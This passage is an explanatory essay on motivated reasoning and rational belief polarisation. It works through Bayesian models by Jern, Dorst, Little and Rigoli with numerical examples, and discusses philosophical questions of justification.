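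Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that differences in trust might account for much of the American division over climate change. Someone who distrusts climate scientists and trusts a news outlet that calls warming a hoax may read both and remain a sceptic, even if she only wants to be right. Distrust can also explain why some people move away from a message. If a listener thinks that a politician is well informed but has interests opposed to hers, his support for a policy gives her a reason to oppose it. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the data fit both this account and motivated reasoning, not that people lack motives. Choosing between the two takes experiments that isolate a motive, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*,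 argue that the most common designs often fail to do so.

### Which beliefs allow people to diverge

Jern and colleagues used Bayesian networks to work out when such divergence is possible. These networks are diagrams with an arrow from each factor to whatever depends directly on it. In the newspaper example, the politician's corruption and the paper's capture each have an arrow to the accusation. Jern and colleagues assumed that two people agree on the whole diagram and on every conditional probability in it, such as the four in the table, and can differ only in their priors for factors with no incoming arrows.

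Under these assumptions, people can move in opposite directions only if some background factor affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis. Capture does this, but the politician's salary probably does not. Anna and Ben might disagree about whether she is badly paid, and therefore about how likely she is to be corrupt. But if her salary affects the paper's reports only by affecting whether she is corrupt, they must still agree on whether an accusation makes corruption more or less likely.

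Jern and colleagues proved that if a diagram does not allow two people's beliefs to move apart, it does not allow them to move towards each other either, so both must move in the same direction or stay put. This contradicts what psychologists had commonly held, that moving apart is always irrational but moving towards each other is sometimes rational. When the researchers assigned random probabilities to the diagrams that allow divergence, between 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs diverged, so divergence does not depend on carefully chosen numbers.

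They then showed how the Stanford students could have polarised without bias. Suppose a supporter gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 and an opponent gives it 0.2, but each thinks that most experts hold the opposite view to their own. Both assume that if the experts are right, 90% of studies find the truth, and that if the experts are wrong, their prejudices spoil the research and studies come out either way equally often. One study on each side is then more probable if the experts are wrong (0.25, for a given order of results) than if they are right (0.09). The conflicting studies therefore give both readers a reason to think that the experts are wrong, so each becomes more confident in their own view. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, the supporter should move from 0.80 to about 0.88 and the opponent from 0.20 to about 0.12.

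Lord and colleagues considered this step a mistake, because each reader uses a belief to help explain away the unwelcome study and then becomes more confident in that belief. The calculation shows that the step can be legitimate, but not that the students reasoned this way, and Jern and colleagues say they do not know what the students assumed. The model also does not easily explain some other experiments, in which only people with strong views diverged.

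One could perhaps make any response look rational by inventing suitable background beliefs. In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, committed Christians became more certain of their faith after reading a story in which church leaders hid evidence against it, while less religious participants became less certain. To reproduce this pattern, Jern and colleagues assumed that secular people think that if Jesus were the son of God, his followers would hardly ever have their faith challenged. Few secular people are likely to have held that belief before the experiment. Jern and colleagues reply that some patterns are irrational whatever a person's background beliefs. For example, a gambler is irrational if he grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green, because no consistent set of probabilities allows every possible outcome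 to support the same claim.

Researchers can also limit this freedom by fitting the networks to measured beliefs, as Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) did in *Rational Irrationality* with experimental data on climate change. Or they can assign people background beliefs as part of the experiment.

### What people do when divergence is correct

Jern and colleagues took the latter course with 417 people recruited online. Participants had to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had. Each class contained two diseases, and a chart showed how common all four were. One doctor in the authors' explanation of the task gives the four diseases these probabilities:

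| Disease | Class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Allozedic | 0.05 |
| L2 | Allozedic | 0.30 |
| Y1 | Hypozedic | 0.40 |
| Y2 | Hypozedic | 0.25 |

The doctor therefore starts with a probability of 0.65 that the disease is hypozedic. Two tests then give incompatible results, one indicating L1 and the other Y1. Since Y1 is eight times as common as L1, the L1 result is probably the error. The doctor should now raise the probability that the disease is hypozedic to about 0.82. A colleague with the opposite priors should become more confident that it is allozedic. The names are meaningless, so nobody has a reason to prefer either answer.

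Participants revised their certainty in the right direction more often than chance would explain, but many did not. Of those who should have become more certain, 43% did so after being asked to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the class of disease. Without that prompt, people who should have become more certain most often became less certain. People did better in a version where the evidence called for doubt, in which 63% became less certain with the prompt and 52% without it.

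Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 American adults and asked what kind of reasoner would respond this way. They compared an ideal Bayesian, who tracks all four diseases at once, with models that can hold only a limited number of guesses. A limited model starts with a few guesses, which may repeat the same disease. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted the test results well, and when too few guesses carry most of the weight, it replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. It can also propose alternatives, which represents thinking harder. In a motivated version, the proposals favour the answer the person wants to be true.

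The model with only two guesses fitted people's behaviour best. It polarised less than the ideal Bayesian on average, because a reasoner that can consider only two possibilities often misses the one that should have made it more confident. Participants behaved similarly. More of them gained certainty in the polarising condition than in the control condition, but the average change in certainty was about the same in both. Limited mental resources, a popular explanation of why people polarise too much, made people polarise too little here.

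A further experiment, with 1,206 people, added a financial motive. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes or a crop pest, and half learned that fixing one of the possible causes would raise their taxes by 5%. These participants said the issue affected them more, but the prospect of the tax had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs, and the models without motivated reasoning fitted better than those with it.

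This is evidence against one kind of motivated reasoning under one rather weak motive, since a hypothetical tax rise is unlikely to matter to people as much as their religion or party. Participants' existing opinions also seem to have affected their initial estimates. Whichever cause the chart favoured, liberals and moderates initially gave a higher probability than the chart alone would suggest to human activity as the cause of acid lakes and soil. Politics may therefore have influenced participants through their initial estimates rather than through the direct effect of the test results.

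### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

In practice, two people who receive the same pair of conflicting studies may not read them in the same way. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that it can be reasonable to examine the unwelcome study more closely. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) applies a version of this argument to guns. Someone who doubts that guns make people safer will be surprised by a study that supports the claim, and because time is limited, it makes sense to spend it on surprising results. Someone who believes that guns do make people safer has the same reason to examine the opposing study. Each finds flaws in a different study, so they no longer have the same evidence, and each may reasonably become more confident in their original view.

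Kelly pointed out that this defence works only for people who do not realise they are being selective. Someone who has fished with a wide-meshed net should not conclude from the catch that the lake contains only big fish. Similarly, a person who knows that she searched only the unwelcome study for flaws should not be impressed that she found flaws only there. If she searched hard and found none, she should become less confident in her own view, because the study turned out better than she expected.

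This limit follows from a general property of the Bayesian models above. Before opening the newspaper, Anna knows that an accusation would raise her probability of corruption to 0.76 and that its absence would lower it to about 0.25. If she weights these two values by how likely she thinks each outcome is, the average is exactly 0.5, where she started. Philosophers use the name Reflection for the requirement that her current probability equal this average. An outsider who has already seen the newspaper can predict that Anna and Ben will diverge, but neither of them can expect in advance to move in a particular direction.

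Dorst objects that real people can predict how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate study at Harvard and at Oxford. He had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. But he could predict that he would accept the distinction if he went to Oxford and reject it if he went to Harvard, as most students at each place did. Either Cohen could expect to become irrational, or rational people do not always satisfy Reflection.

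### Dorst's word searches

Dorst defends the second possibility by appealing to ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure what they should conclude. His main example is a word puzzle. Haley knows that a fair coin has been tossed and that she will see a string of letters and blanks. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make an English word, as P\_A\_ET can. If it landed tails, no word will fit. She has seven seconds to look for a word. If she finds one, such as "planet", she can be certain that the coin landed heads. If she finds nothing, she may suspect that she is missing something obvious.

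Suppose she finds a word half the time when there is one. On the standard Bayesian view, if she finds nothing, her probability of heads should fall to one-third. Dorst thinks she should also respond to faint hints that the string looks like a word, even though she cannot be sure whether she has picked up any. In his model, if there is a word and she misses it, the hints should bring her probability of heads to two-thirds.

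| What happens | How often | Standard model | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average probability of heads | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In Dorst's model, Haley's probability of heads is never further from the truth than in the standard model, and in the middle case it is closer, yet she can expect it to rise. If Thomas does the same puzzles with the rule reversed, so that a word exists only when the coin landed tails, he can expect his probability of heads to fall.

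After many tosses and puzzles, the small shifts add up. Haley becomes nearly certain that more than half of the coins landed heads, and Thomas that fewer than half did, as both could have predicted. This requires them to forget each string of letters after they have settled on a probability, so that they cannot recheck their reasoning. Dorst proves that they can still expect each step to make them more accurate about the coins.

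Dorst thinks that looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word. Someone who finds one has clear evidence, but someone who doesn't may simply have missed it. The way people's opinions drift therefore depends on which arguments they examine. Since people are generally better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, someone who cares only about accuracy may have good reason to examine those. In Dorst's simulations, agents always chose the study they expected to improve their accuracy most, and they still split into two camps. This account fits his reading of earlier experiments, in which telling people to be unbiased did little to stop them from favouring their own side, but getting them to examine both sides equally did stop them.

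A standard Bayesian would object that Haley learns something from a failed search too, so one-third is the right answer whether or not there was a word. Dorst replies that this wrongly assumes people can always tell exactly what they have learned. His reply is plausible for a single puzzle, but less so for a long series. At the start, Haley can see that she will end up nearly certain of a claim that has only an even chance of being true. Dorst accepts this, but defends her because she expects every step to make her more accurate about how the coins landed, which is the question she cares about. He also conjectures that predictable polarisation would be impossible if each step also had to make her more accurate about what it is rational to believe about the coins. This is a large concession, because anyone who suspects that her beliefs have been drifting has good reason to care about what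 it is rational to believe.

Dorst also tried the puzzles on people. On average, participants in Haley's position gave heads a probability of 57.7%, and those in Thomas's position gave it 36.3%. To rule out the possibility that people simply underreact to weak evidence, he had other participants draw marbles from urns, which gave evidence that was sometimes weak but easy to interpret. The urn participants diverged much less. The comparison supports his account, but it does not show that the people doing word puzzles were rational. If they underrated their own skill at finding words, they would have given too little weight to a failed search, and that ordinary mistake would have produced the same pattern.

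## What motivated reasoning is and how it changes a chain of inference

Nobody in the last few examples cared which conclusion was true. Anna and Ben disagreed about the politician only because they trusted the newspaper differently. Now suppose that Anna spent two years campaigning for the congestion charge before the city published its air measurements. She still has to give up one of her three beliefs, and logic still doesn't determine which, but she now has a stake in the choice. If she gives up the belief that traffic fell, she has to accept that her campaign achieved nothing. If she gives up the belief that lower emissions mean cleaner air, she can say that the charge worked and that something else, perhaps wood stoves, kept the air from getting cleaner. If this difference affects which belief she drops, her reasoning is motivated.

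### Kunda's account

Much later work builds on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). She distinguished the accuracy motive, the wish to reach a correct conclusion whatever it is, from directional motives, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion. Both work by changing which beliefs and mental strategies a person uses to search memory, build an explanation or weigh evidence. Someone who wants to be accurate relies on the strategies that seem most appropriate to the question, while someone with a directional motive relies on those that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

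Kunda also held that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for it. Anna cannot decide that the air is cleaner if every monitoring station in the city shows otherwise, but she can wonder whether wood stoves are to blame. This limit helps explain why people rarely notice that their reasoning is motivated, since they have an argument for their conclusion and it may be a decent one.

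A forecaster therefore needs to know both what Anna wants and which justifications she can come up with. A campaigner who knows some chemistry can think of justifications that a less informed one can't. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies disputes over scientific facts, explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, so careful thought does not always prevent the problem.

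### What motivated reasoning is not

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not it is welcome. A hypochondriac who takes every headache as further evidence of a tumour is confirming a belief he wishes were false. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) separated this bias from the tendency to favour what one hopes is true, using news about presidential polls in an experiment that Little (2019) cites in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. People revised their beliefs heavily when the news contradicted what they expected but matched what they hoped. A scientist who has defended a theory for twenty years is harder to classify, because she may now care only about not having been wrong, which gives her a directional motive to favour whatever she already believes.

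Belief bias is judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. It can occur even when nobody cares about the conclusion. For example, people may accept the argument "all oaks are trees, and some trees lose their leaves, so some oaks lose their leaves". The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. Belief bias is hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning when a conclusion is both believable and welcome. An opponent of the charge who already believes that it raises prices might accept the invalid argument "anything that raises prices hurts the poor, and the charge hurts the poor, so the charge raises prices". His mistake alone does not show whether he accepted the argument because he believed the conclusion or because it suited him.

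Some writers use "self-deception" for all motivated reasoning, while others reserve it for people who at some level know or suspect the truth. Anna need not suspect anything if stoves were the first thing she thought of. A man who finds a lump and keeps putting off seeing a doctor is a borderline case. His delay suggests he suspects the lump is serious, yet he may sincerely think he is too busy to go.

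A motivated reasoner believes what she says, unlike a liar. The boundary between the two is unclear for a salesman who starts by exaggerating what a product can do and, after a year of defending it to customers, comes to believe his own pitch.

People may also repeat their party's line in a survey without believing it. Little cites two studies from 2015, by Bullock and colleagues and by Prior and colleagues, in which partisan differences over political facts shrank when researchers paid for correct answers. Payment may have made people admit what they already thought, or, as Little suggests more speculatively, it may have changed how they thought about the question. Their answers did not become much more accurate, so payment did not simply bring out knowledge they had been hiding. It is especially hard to classify someone who has never thought about the unemployment rate and gives whichever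 answer suits her party. She has no private belief to misreport, and she may start to believe her answer once she has given it.

### Where a motive can act

A directional motive can affect which evidence a person looks at, how good she judges it to be, how she remembers it later, or when she decides that she has seen enough.

Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, cite Taber and Lodge's (2006) view that people tend to seek out arguments for their own political convictions when they are free to choose. Someone who does this can judge every article fairly and still end up with one-sided evidence.

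In a 1987 study of how people judge evidence, Kunda had them read an article claiming that caffeine causes serious health problems in women but not in men. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. The heavy consumers had more reason to hope it was wrong, but they may also have had more experience of drinking coffee without falling ill. Men are a useful comparison because the heavy consumers among them had the same experience but nothing to fear from the article.

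The effect on memory is less certain. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) lists memory among the areas where researchers have found that people favor material that agrees with their beliefs. But a campaigner who expects to be challenged has good reason to remember the other side's arguments, so a motive could also help people remember material that disagrees with their beliefs.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied when people stop waiting for more evidence and accept a result. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the procedure. Participants thought they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant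 they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

Ditto and Lopez concluded that people demand more proof of an unwelcome result than of a welcome one. Another, less interesting explanation is that most people assume they are healthy, so those who thought green meant healthy expected the test strip to change. It is reasonable to wait longer for a change one expects.

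A person who judges every item fairly can still bias her conclusion by choosing when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose reports about the charge are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and Anna reads up to five of them, one at a time. If she always reads all five, she has a 50% chance of finding a favourable majority. If she stops as soon as the favourable reports are ahead, the chance rises to about 69%. The reports she reads still balance on average, because when the favourable ones never get ahead, she reads all five and the unfavourable ones outnumber them by just over two on average. Her conclusion becomes biased when she forgets the count and remembers only that the evidence was on her side.

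### Do small biases multiply?

Since a motive can act at each of these points, one might argue informally that small biases multiply into a large one. Suppose the motive multiplies the odds of the welcome conclusion by 1.2 at each of the four points. The combined factor is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, which raises an even chance to 67%. If Anna's friends share the bias and have filtered the evidence in the same four ways before passing it on, there are eight factors and the probability is 81%.

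The arithmetic is correct, but experiments do not supply the factors. They usually measure how highly people rate a study or how many articles of each kind they choose, and neither is a change in odds. Suppose that Anna gives favourable reports 12% too much weight, so that a report that should multiply her odds by 3 multiplies them by 3 to the power of 1.12. If she reads one favourable and one unfavourable report of that strength, they should cancel out, but her odds rise by a factor of 1.14. With reports that should each change the odds by a factor of 20, the error is a factor of 1.43. After ten pairs of the weaker reports, it is a factor of 3.7. The same 12% can therefore produce a small or large error, depending on how many reports she reads and how strong they are.

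The stages also overlap. Someone who reads only favourable articles has no unfavourable ones to misjudge or forget, so a strong bias in choosing evidence reduces the effect of the later biases. A person who knows her reading was one-sided can also allow for it, as Kelly's fisherman should allow for the holes in his net.

The argument also assumes that all the biases push in the same direction and that nothing limits them. Anna may want the charge to have worked but care more about being known as fair. On Kunda's account, her final conclusion must also seem reasonable to her, however many biases helped produce it. The informal argument is a good reason not to assume that the total bias is small because the bias at one stage is small, but it does not support any particular figure for the total.

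### Little's model

Andrew Little, a political scientist, expressed the two motives in a single formula. In Little's model, a person settles on a conclusion, meaning a single best guess, and chooses the one that maximises:

log(posterior probability of the conclusion) + value of holding the conclusion

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability after the evidence arrives. For a quantity that can take any value, it is a probability density, the height of a curve. The logarithm represents the accuracy motive and the value represents the directional motive. Little does not claim that people consciously do this calculation.

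Suppose a newspaper reports a score for the performance of a politician Anna supports, on a scale where 0 is average. Before she reads the report, her estimates of that performance form a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (a measure of spread). The reported score is −2, which is the true performance plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Since the report is as reliable as Anna's prior estimate, Bayes' rule puts her new mean halfway between 0 and −2, at −1, and halves the variance to 0.5. A reader who wanted only to be accurate would estimate the performance at −1 and attribute the other −1 to noise.

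Now suppose each extra unit of performance is worth one unit of value to Anna, so the value has a slope of 1. With a variance of 0.5, moving her conclusion from −1 to x lowers the log posterior by (x + 1)².

| Conclusion | Loss of plausibility | Gain in value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
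| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Her best conclusion is −0.5. Since the report was −2, she must judge the noise to be −1.5 instead of −1. She accepts that the politician did badly, but less badly than the evidence suggests, and attributes more of the bad report to chance.

In general, the distortion equals the slope of the value multiplied by the posterior variance, here 1 × 0.5. It grows with uncertainty because when many answers are almost equally plausible, Anna can move to one she prefers with little loss of plausibility. If the noise had a variance of 3, the Bayesian mean would be −0.5 and the posterior variance 0.75, so she would conclude 0.25, rating the politician better than average after reading a bad report. If the noise had a variance of only 1/9, the Bayesian mean would be −1.8 and she would conclude −1.7.

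Under this formula, Anna also seems to respond more strongly to bad news than to good, because either kind reduces the uncertainty that allowed her to distort her conclusion. Before reading anything, she has a variance of 1, so she would already conclude 1. The report of −2 moves her down by 1.5, to −0.5, while an unmotivated reader moves down by only 1. A report of +2 would move her up by only 0.5, to 1.5.

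This assumes that she remembers both her undistorted estimate and her conclusion. If she forgets the estimate and treats her conclusion of 1 as her new prior mean, again with a variance of 1, a report three units lower moves her down by 1 and a report three units higher moves her up by 2. The polling experiment, in which people responded strongly to welcome surprises, fits this second case better. Little points out that when conclusions become priors, people with different wishes may appear to have started with different priors.

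### Beliefs bent to protect other beliefs

A core belief is one that a person wants to hold for its own sake. An auxiliary belief matters to her only because it bears on a core belief. Anna's belief about the politician is core, and her belief about the newspaper may be auxiliary. Suppose the newspaper may be biased against the politician, so that its report equals the politician's performance, minus the bias, plus noise. Performance, bias and noise each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the report is −3. An unmotivated reader would attribute the low report equally to all three, and estimate performance at −1, bias at 1 and noise at −1.

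With a slope of 1, Anna raises her conclusion about performance by two-thirds, to −1/3. Bias and noise must then account for the missing two-thirds, most plausibly in equal parts, so she puts the bias at 4/3 and the noise at −4/3. She now distrusts the newspaper more than the evidence warrants, although she never wanted to distrust it.

Motivated reasoning distorts an auxiliary belief most when that belief is closely tied to the core belief. In the model, the distortion equals the slope multiplied by the covariance, which measures how much higher estimates of the politician's performance go with higher estimates of the newspaper's bias once the report is known. If Anna already knows almost exactly how biased the newspaper is, the covariance is close to zero and she blames noise instead. If she has read so much of its coverage that chance errors have averaged out, she can only blame bias,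 and her belief about the bias is distorted almost as much as her belief about the politician.

Little uses the same reasoning to explain why members of advantaged groups may believe that others discriminate against them. The belief lets them reconcile a high opinion of their ability with modest success. Little explains imposter syndrome by the opposite motive. Someone who is uncomfortable thinking too highly of herself may attribute her success to luck.

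The model helps a forecaster guess which premise a person will give up. Other things being equal, it will be one that the person is unsure about and whose rejection does most to protect a core belief. In Anna's case that is probably the link between emissions and air quality. The model also implies that correcting an auxiliary belief may have a limited effect. If somebody proved to Anna exactly how biased the newspaper was, the distortion of her view of the politician would fall only from two-thirds to a half, because she could still blame noise. The model's main weakness is that Little takes the value function as given. Unless researchers measure people's wishes separately, they can choose a slope for that function to fit almost any conclusion.

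### Belief as an unconscious decision

Rigoli proposes a model in which the value of a belief can also depend on whether the belief is true. In this model, a person first uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each hypothesis. They then unconsciously calculate the expected value of accepting each one, and consciously believe the one with the highest expected value. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists, but suggests that people already choose their beliefs this way without realising it.

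Suppose Ben's evidence gives a 0.7 probability that the mayor is corrupt. A true belief is worth 5 to him and a false one is worth 2. The expected value of believing that she is corrupt is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, and that of believing that she is honest is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, so he believes that she is corrupt. Now suppose that Ben's friends all admire the mayor, and that agreeing with them is worth an extra 2 to him whether or not they are right. The expected value of believing that she is honest rises to 4.9, so he believes that instead. He now needs a probability above five-sixths, rather than one-half, to believe that she is corrupt. This is a precise version of the higher standard of proof that Ditto and Lopez described.

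Rigoli says his model does not predict optimism. If Ben would be better off with an honest mayor, he gets that benefit whatever he believes, so it doesn't favour either belief. Only what he gains or loses by holding a belief affects it, including the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Rigoli cites Harris and colleagues (2009), who asked people how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their judgement by building a fence than when he could do nothing. Underestimating the danger is a worse mistake when a warning could save the child. The result fits the model, but people may have given a cautious figure without believing it.

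The two models treat wishes more alike than this contrast suggests. In Little's model, the value comes from holding a conclusion, like Ben's extra 2 for agreeing with his friends. When value comes from there, both models predict that people lean towards the answer they want to hold. The bias takes a different form in each, as Little's reasoner shifts her estimate by some amount, while Rigoli's accepts one hypothesis outright until the evidence passes a threshold. Rigoli also defines confidence as the gap between the two expected values, so doubling all the values would double Ben's confidence with no change in the evidence, which seems wrong. Rigoli accepts that his model is flexible enough to be partly a "just so" story, but argues that it makes some distinctive predictions.

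### What motivated reasoning might be for

Rigoli notes that some evolutionary theorists think people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A speaker who believes her own false claim shows fewer signs of lying, and others may punish her less if they discover the claim is false.

Kahan expects that when a position on a factual question has become a sign of belonging to a group, members will fit "all manner of information" to it, from expert reports to what they see for themselves. He calls their goal identity protection, and he argues that it can serve the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. It does harm when many people reason this way, because voters may then never agree on facts that a policy depends on.

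Carter and McKenna summarise a survey by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) that fits this account. Among Americans on the political left, 68% thought most scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with 12% on the right. Fewer people on the left (20%) than on the right (37%) thought most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be buried safely. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences had found a scientific consensus on both. Each side was less likely to recognise a consensus that conflicted with its politics, although the same pattern could arise if the two sides got their news from different places. If people reason to protect their identity, skill at reasoning may also make them better at defending their group's position, an idea that Kahan tested in an experiment on numeracy.

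Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning evolved for argument. According to Rigoli, who defends a rival view, their theory is that people reason well when they discuss a question together and badly when they think alone. On this view, someone who argues mainly for her own side is behaving like a lawyer in court, and other people supply the opposing case. Defending a conclusion is enough to make her argue this way, even if she does not want it to be true.

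The two theories make different predictions about groups. Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to move a group towards agreement and a fairly accurate view. Rigoli expects this only if the members are strongly motivated to be impartial, because otherwise they will try to persuade each other of whatever suits them. Kahan's theory supports Rigoli's prediction for groups whose members share an identity, because nobody may be willing to argue the other side. Mercier and Sperber's prediction is more plausible for a group such as a jury, whose members start with different views and have no common loyalty to defend.

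### Whether such beliefs are justified

Motivated reasoning sometimes leads to true beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether those beliefs are justified. Carter and McKenna describe a student, Tim, who blindly trusts whatever opinions the people around him approve of. His family happens to approve of sound climate science, so he has good evidence that human activity is warming the planet, and he believes it on that evidence. If his family had disapproved, he would have rejected the same conclusion. Carter and McKenna argue that Tim's belief is unjustified because, although he has good reasons for it, he does not properly base it on them.

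Carter and McKenna argue that whether Tim is sensible to defer to people who know more than he does depends on why he defers. It is reasonable to trust people because they are likely to be right but not, on a factual question, just because they share one's values. One might also defend Tim on the ground that he relies on good evidence, unlike a racist juror who ignores compelling testimony and convicts out of prejudice. Carter and McKenna respond with the example of Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same three in a Frenchman's. She now believes something on good evidence, but only because of the mapmaker's nationality.

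Rae's belief seems unjustified, but it is less clear that Tim's case is similar, or that it involves motivated reasoning at all. A person can trust their family blindly without wanting a particular conclusion to be true, and Carter and McKenna say they are leaving aside desires such as the wish to fit in. The comparison with Rae is more convincing if Tim accepts the evidence because he wants his family's approval.

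Carter and McKenna's argument also leads to a more worrying case, in which Diane holds the same belief as Tim but judges the evidence on its merits. Then she reads about motivated reasoning and realises she cannot rule out having reasoned as Tim did. On some theories of justification, this doubt makes her belief unjustified, even though her reasoning was sound. Carter and McKenna do not claim to have proved this, and they concede that real people's reasons are more complicated than those in their examples. If Diane's doubt did undermine her belief, the same kind of doubt could undermine almost any political opinion, which many philosophers would take as evidence against those theories of justification.

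### Motivated and reasonable rejection of a premise

Anna rejects her belief that lower emissions mean cleaner air, and Rae's case suggests a way to test whether that rejection is motivated. It is motivated if she would have kept the belief had she campaigned against the charge, with the same evidence and background beliefs. Whether it is reasonable depends instead on whether her evidence counts more strongly against this belief than against the other two. A rejection can be both motivated and reasonable, since wood stoves may really be to blame even if Anna thought of them only because she wanted to save the charge.

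The test has to change what Anna wants without changing how probable she finds the conclusion. She can have good reason to doubt a premise because it leads to an improbable conclusion, as in Moore's reversal, but not because it leads to an unpleasant one. The consequences of a mistake must also stay the same. A patient facing a dangerous operation can sensibly ask for a second test even if she thinks the first result is quite likely to be right.

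Nobody can observe how Anna would have reasoned with a different campaign, but an observer can check whether she applies her new doubt consistently. Suppose another city introduces a charge, its emissions fall, and its air becomes cleaner. If Anna thinks the link between emissions and air quality is too weak for her own city's measurements to count against a charge, she should also hesitate to treat the other city's cleaner air as evidence that charges work.

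## Telling motivated reasoning apart from different starting beliefs

Watching how Anna judges another city's air would catch some motivated reasoning, but she may have sound reasons for treating the two cities differently. Ideally, researchers would change what a person wants, leave everything else alone, and see whether the conclusion changes. This is hard because a wish and a starting belief can have the same effect on a person's conclusion.

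### A wish that works like a prior

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) models a person who picks the conclusion for which the log posterior probability plus the value of holding that conclusion is highest. It shows that any such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary reasoner who has no wishes, starts from a different prior, and ends up with the same beliefs whatever the evidence. Motivated reasoning and a different prior are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, so the data cannot be used to tell them apart.

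The core of the result takes only a few lines. Write C for a conclusion, E for the evidence and v for the value of holding C. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of C is P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ P(E). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the person maximises:

log P(C) + log P(E | C) − log P(E) + v

P(E) is the same for every conclusion, so it makes no difference to the choice and can go. And since v is the logarithm of eᵛ, it combines with the prior:

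log [P(C) × eᵛ] + log P(E | C)

A reasoner with no wishes would maximise the same quantity if her prior for each conclusion were P(C) × eᵛ, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of value therefore has the same effect as making a conclusion's prior probability about 2.7 times as high relative to the other conclusions.

Anna's estimates of how the politician she supports would perform formed a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each unit of performance was worth one unit of value to her. Multiplying that curve by eᵛ moves its mean to 1 without changing its shape. Anna is therefore equivalent to a reader, Carla, who does not care about the politician but starts out expecting a performance of 1. The newspaper's report is as reliable as either woman's prior, so Carla ends halfway between 1 and the performance it reports.

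| Reported score | Unmotivated reader who starts at 0 | Anna | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Carla's example also explains why Anna seemed to respond more strongly to bad news than to good. A report of −2 is three units below what Carla expected, while a report of +2 is only one unit above it. She moves half the distance each time, so her estimate falls by 1.5 units after the bad report and rises by 0.5 after the good one.

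The same thing happens with probabilities. Anna began with a probability of 0.2 that the congestion charge would hurt shops, and the news from the nearby town raised it to about 0.43. The 0.2 may have been her honest estimate, or an impartial reading of what she knew may have supported 0.5, as it did for Ben, and her wish for the charge to succeed divided the odds by four. She would respond in the same way to that news, and to all later news, in either case.

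Little concludes that comparing how partisans respond to information does not help detect motives. The same result means that finding priors that would make a response rational is not meaningful evidence that motives were absent. Jern and colleagues showed that the Stanford students could have polarised over capital punishment without any bias. The polarisation therefore does not prove bias, but their finding gives no reason to think the students were unbiased.

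### What the equivalence assumes

The most important assumption is that the motive does not change with the evidence. Suppose a critical report makes Anna protective, so that each unit of performance becomes worth 2 to her, while a favourable report leaves the value at 1. She would then conclude 0 after a report of −2 and 1.5 after a report of +2. To match her, Carla would have to start at 2 if the report is critical and at 1 if it is favourable, which she cannot do because her starting belief is set before she sees the report.

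Anna's wish must also enter the calculation only once and not change how she reads the evidence. Suppose she applies it again with each report, multiplying her odds by an extra 1.2 each time. Ten reports that cancel each other out would then leave Carla's odds where they started but raise Anna's about sixfold. Carla could match this only by misjudging how strong the reports are, which is a different explanation from an unusual prior.

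A more technical condition is that the value of a conclusion must not grow so fast that it always outweighs the loss of plausibility, because then no conclusion would be best. The observer must also have no independent way of learning Anna's impartial prior. Asking her before she reads anything does not help, because she would already answer 1.

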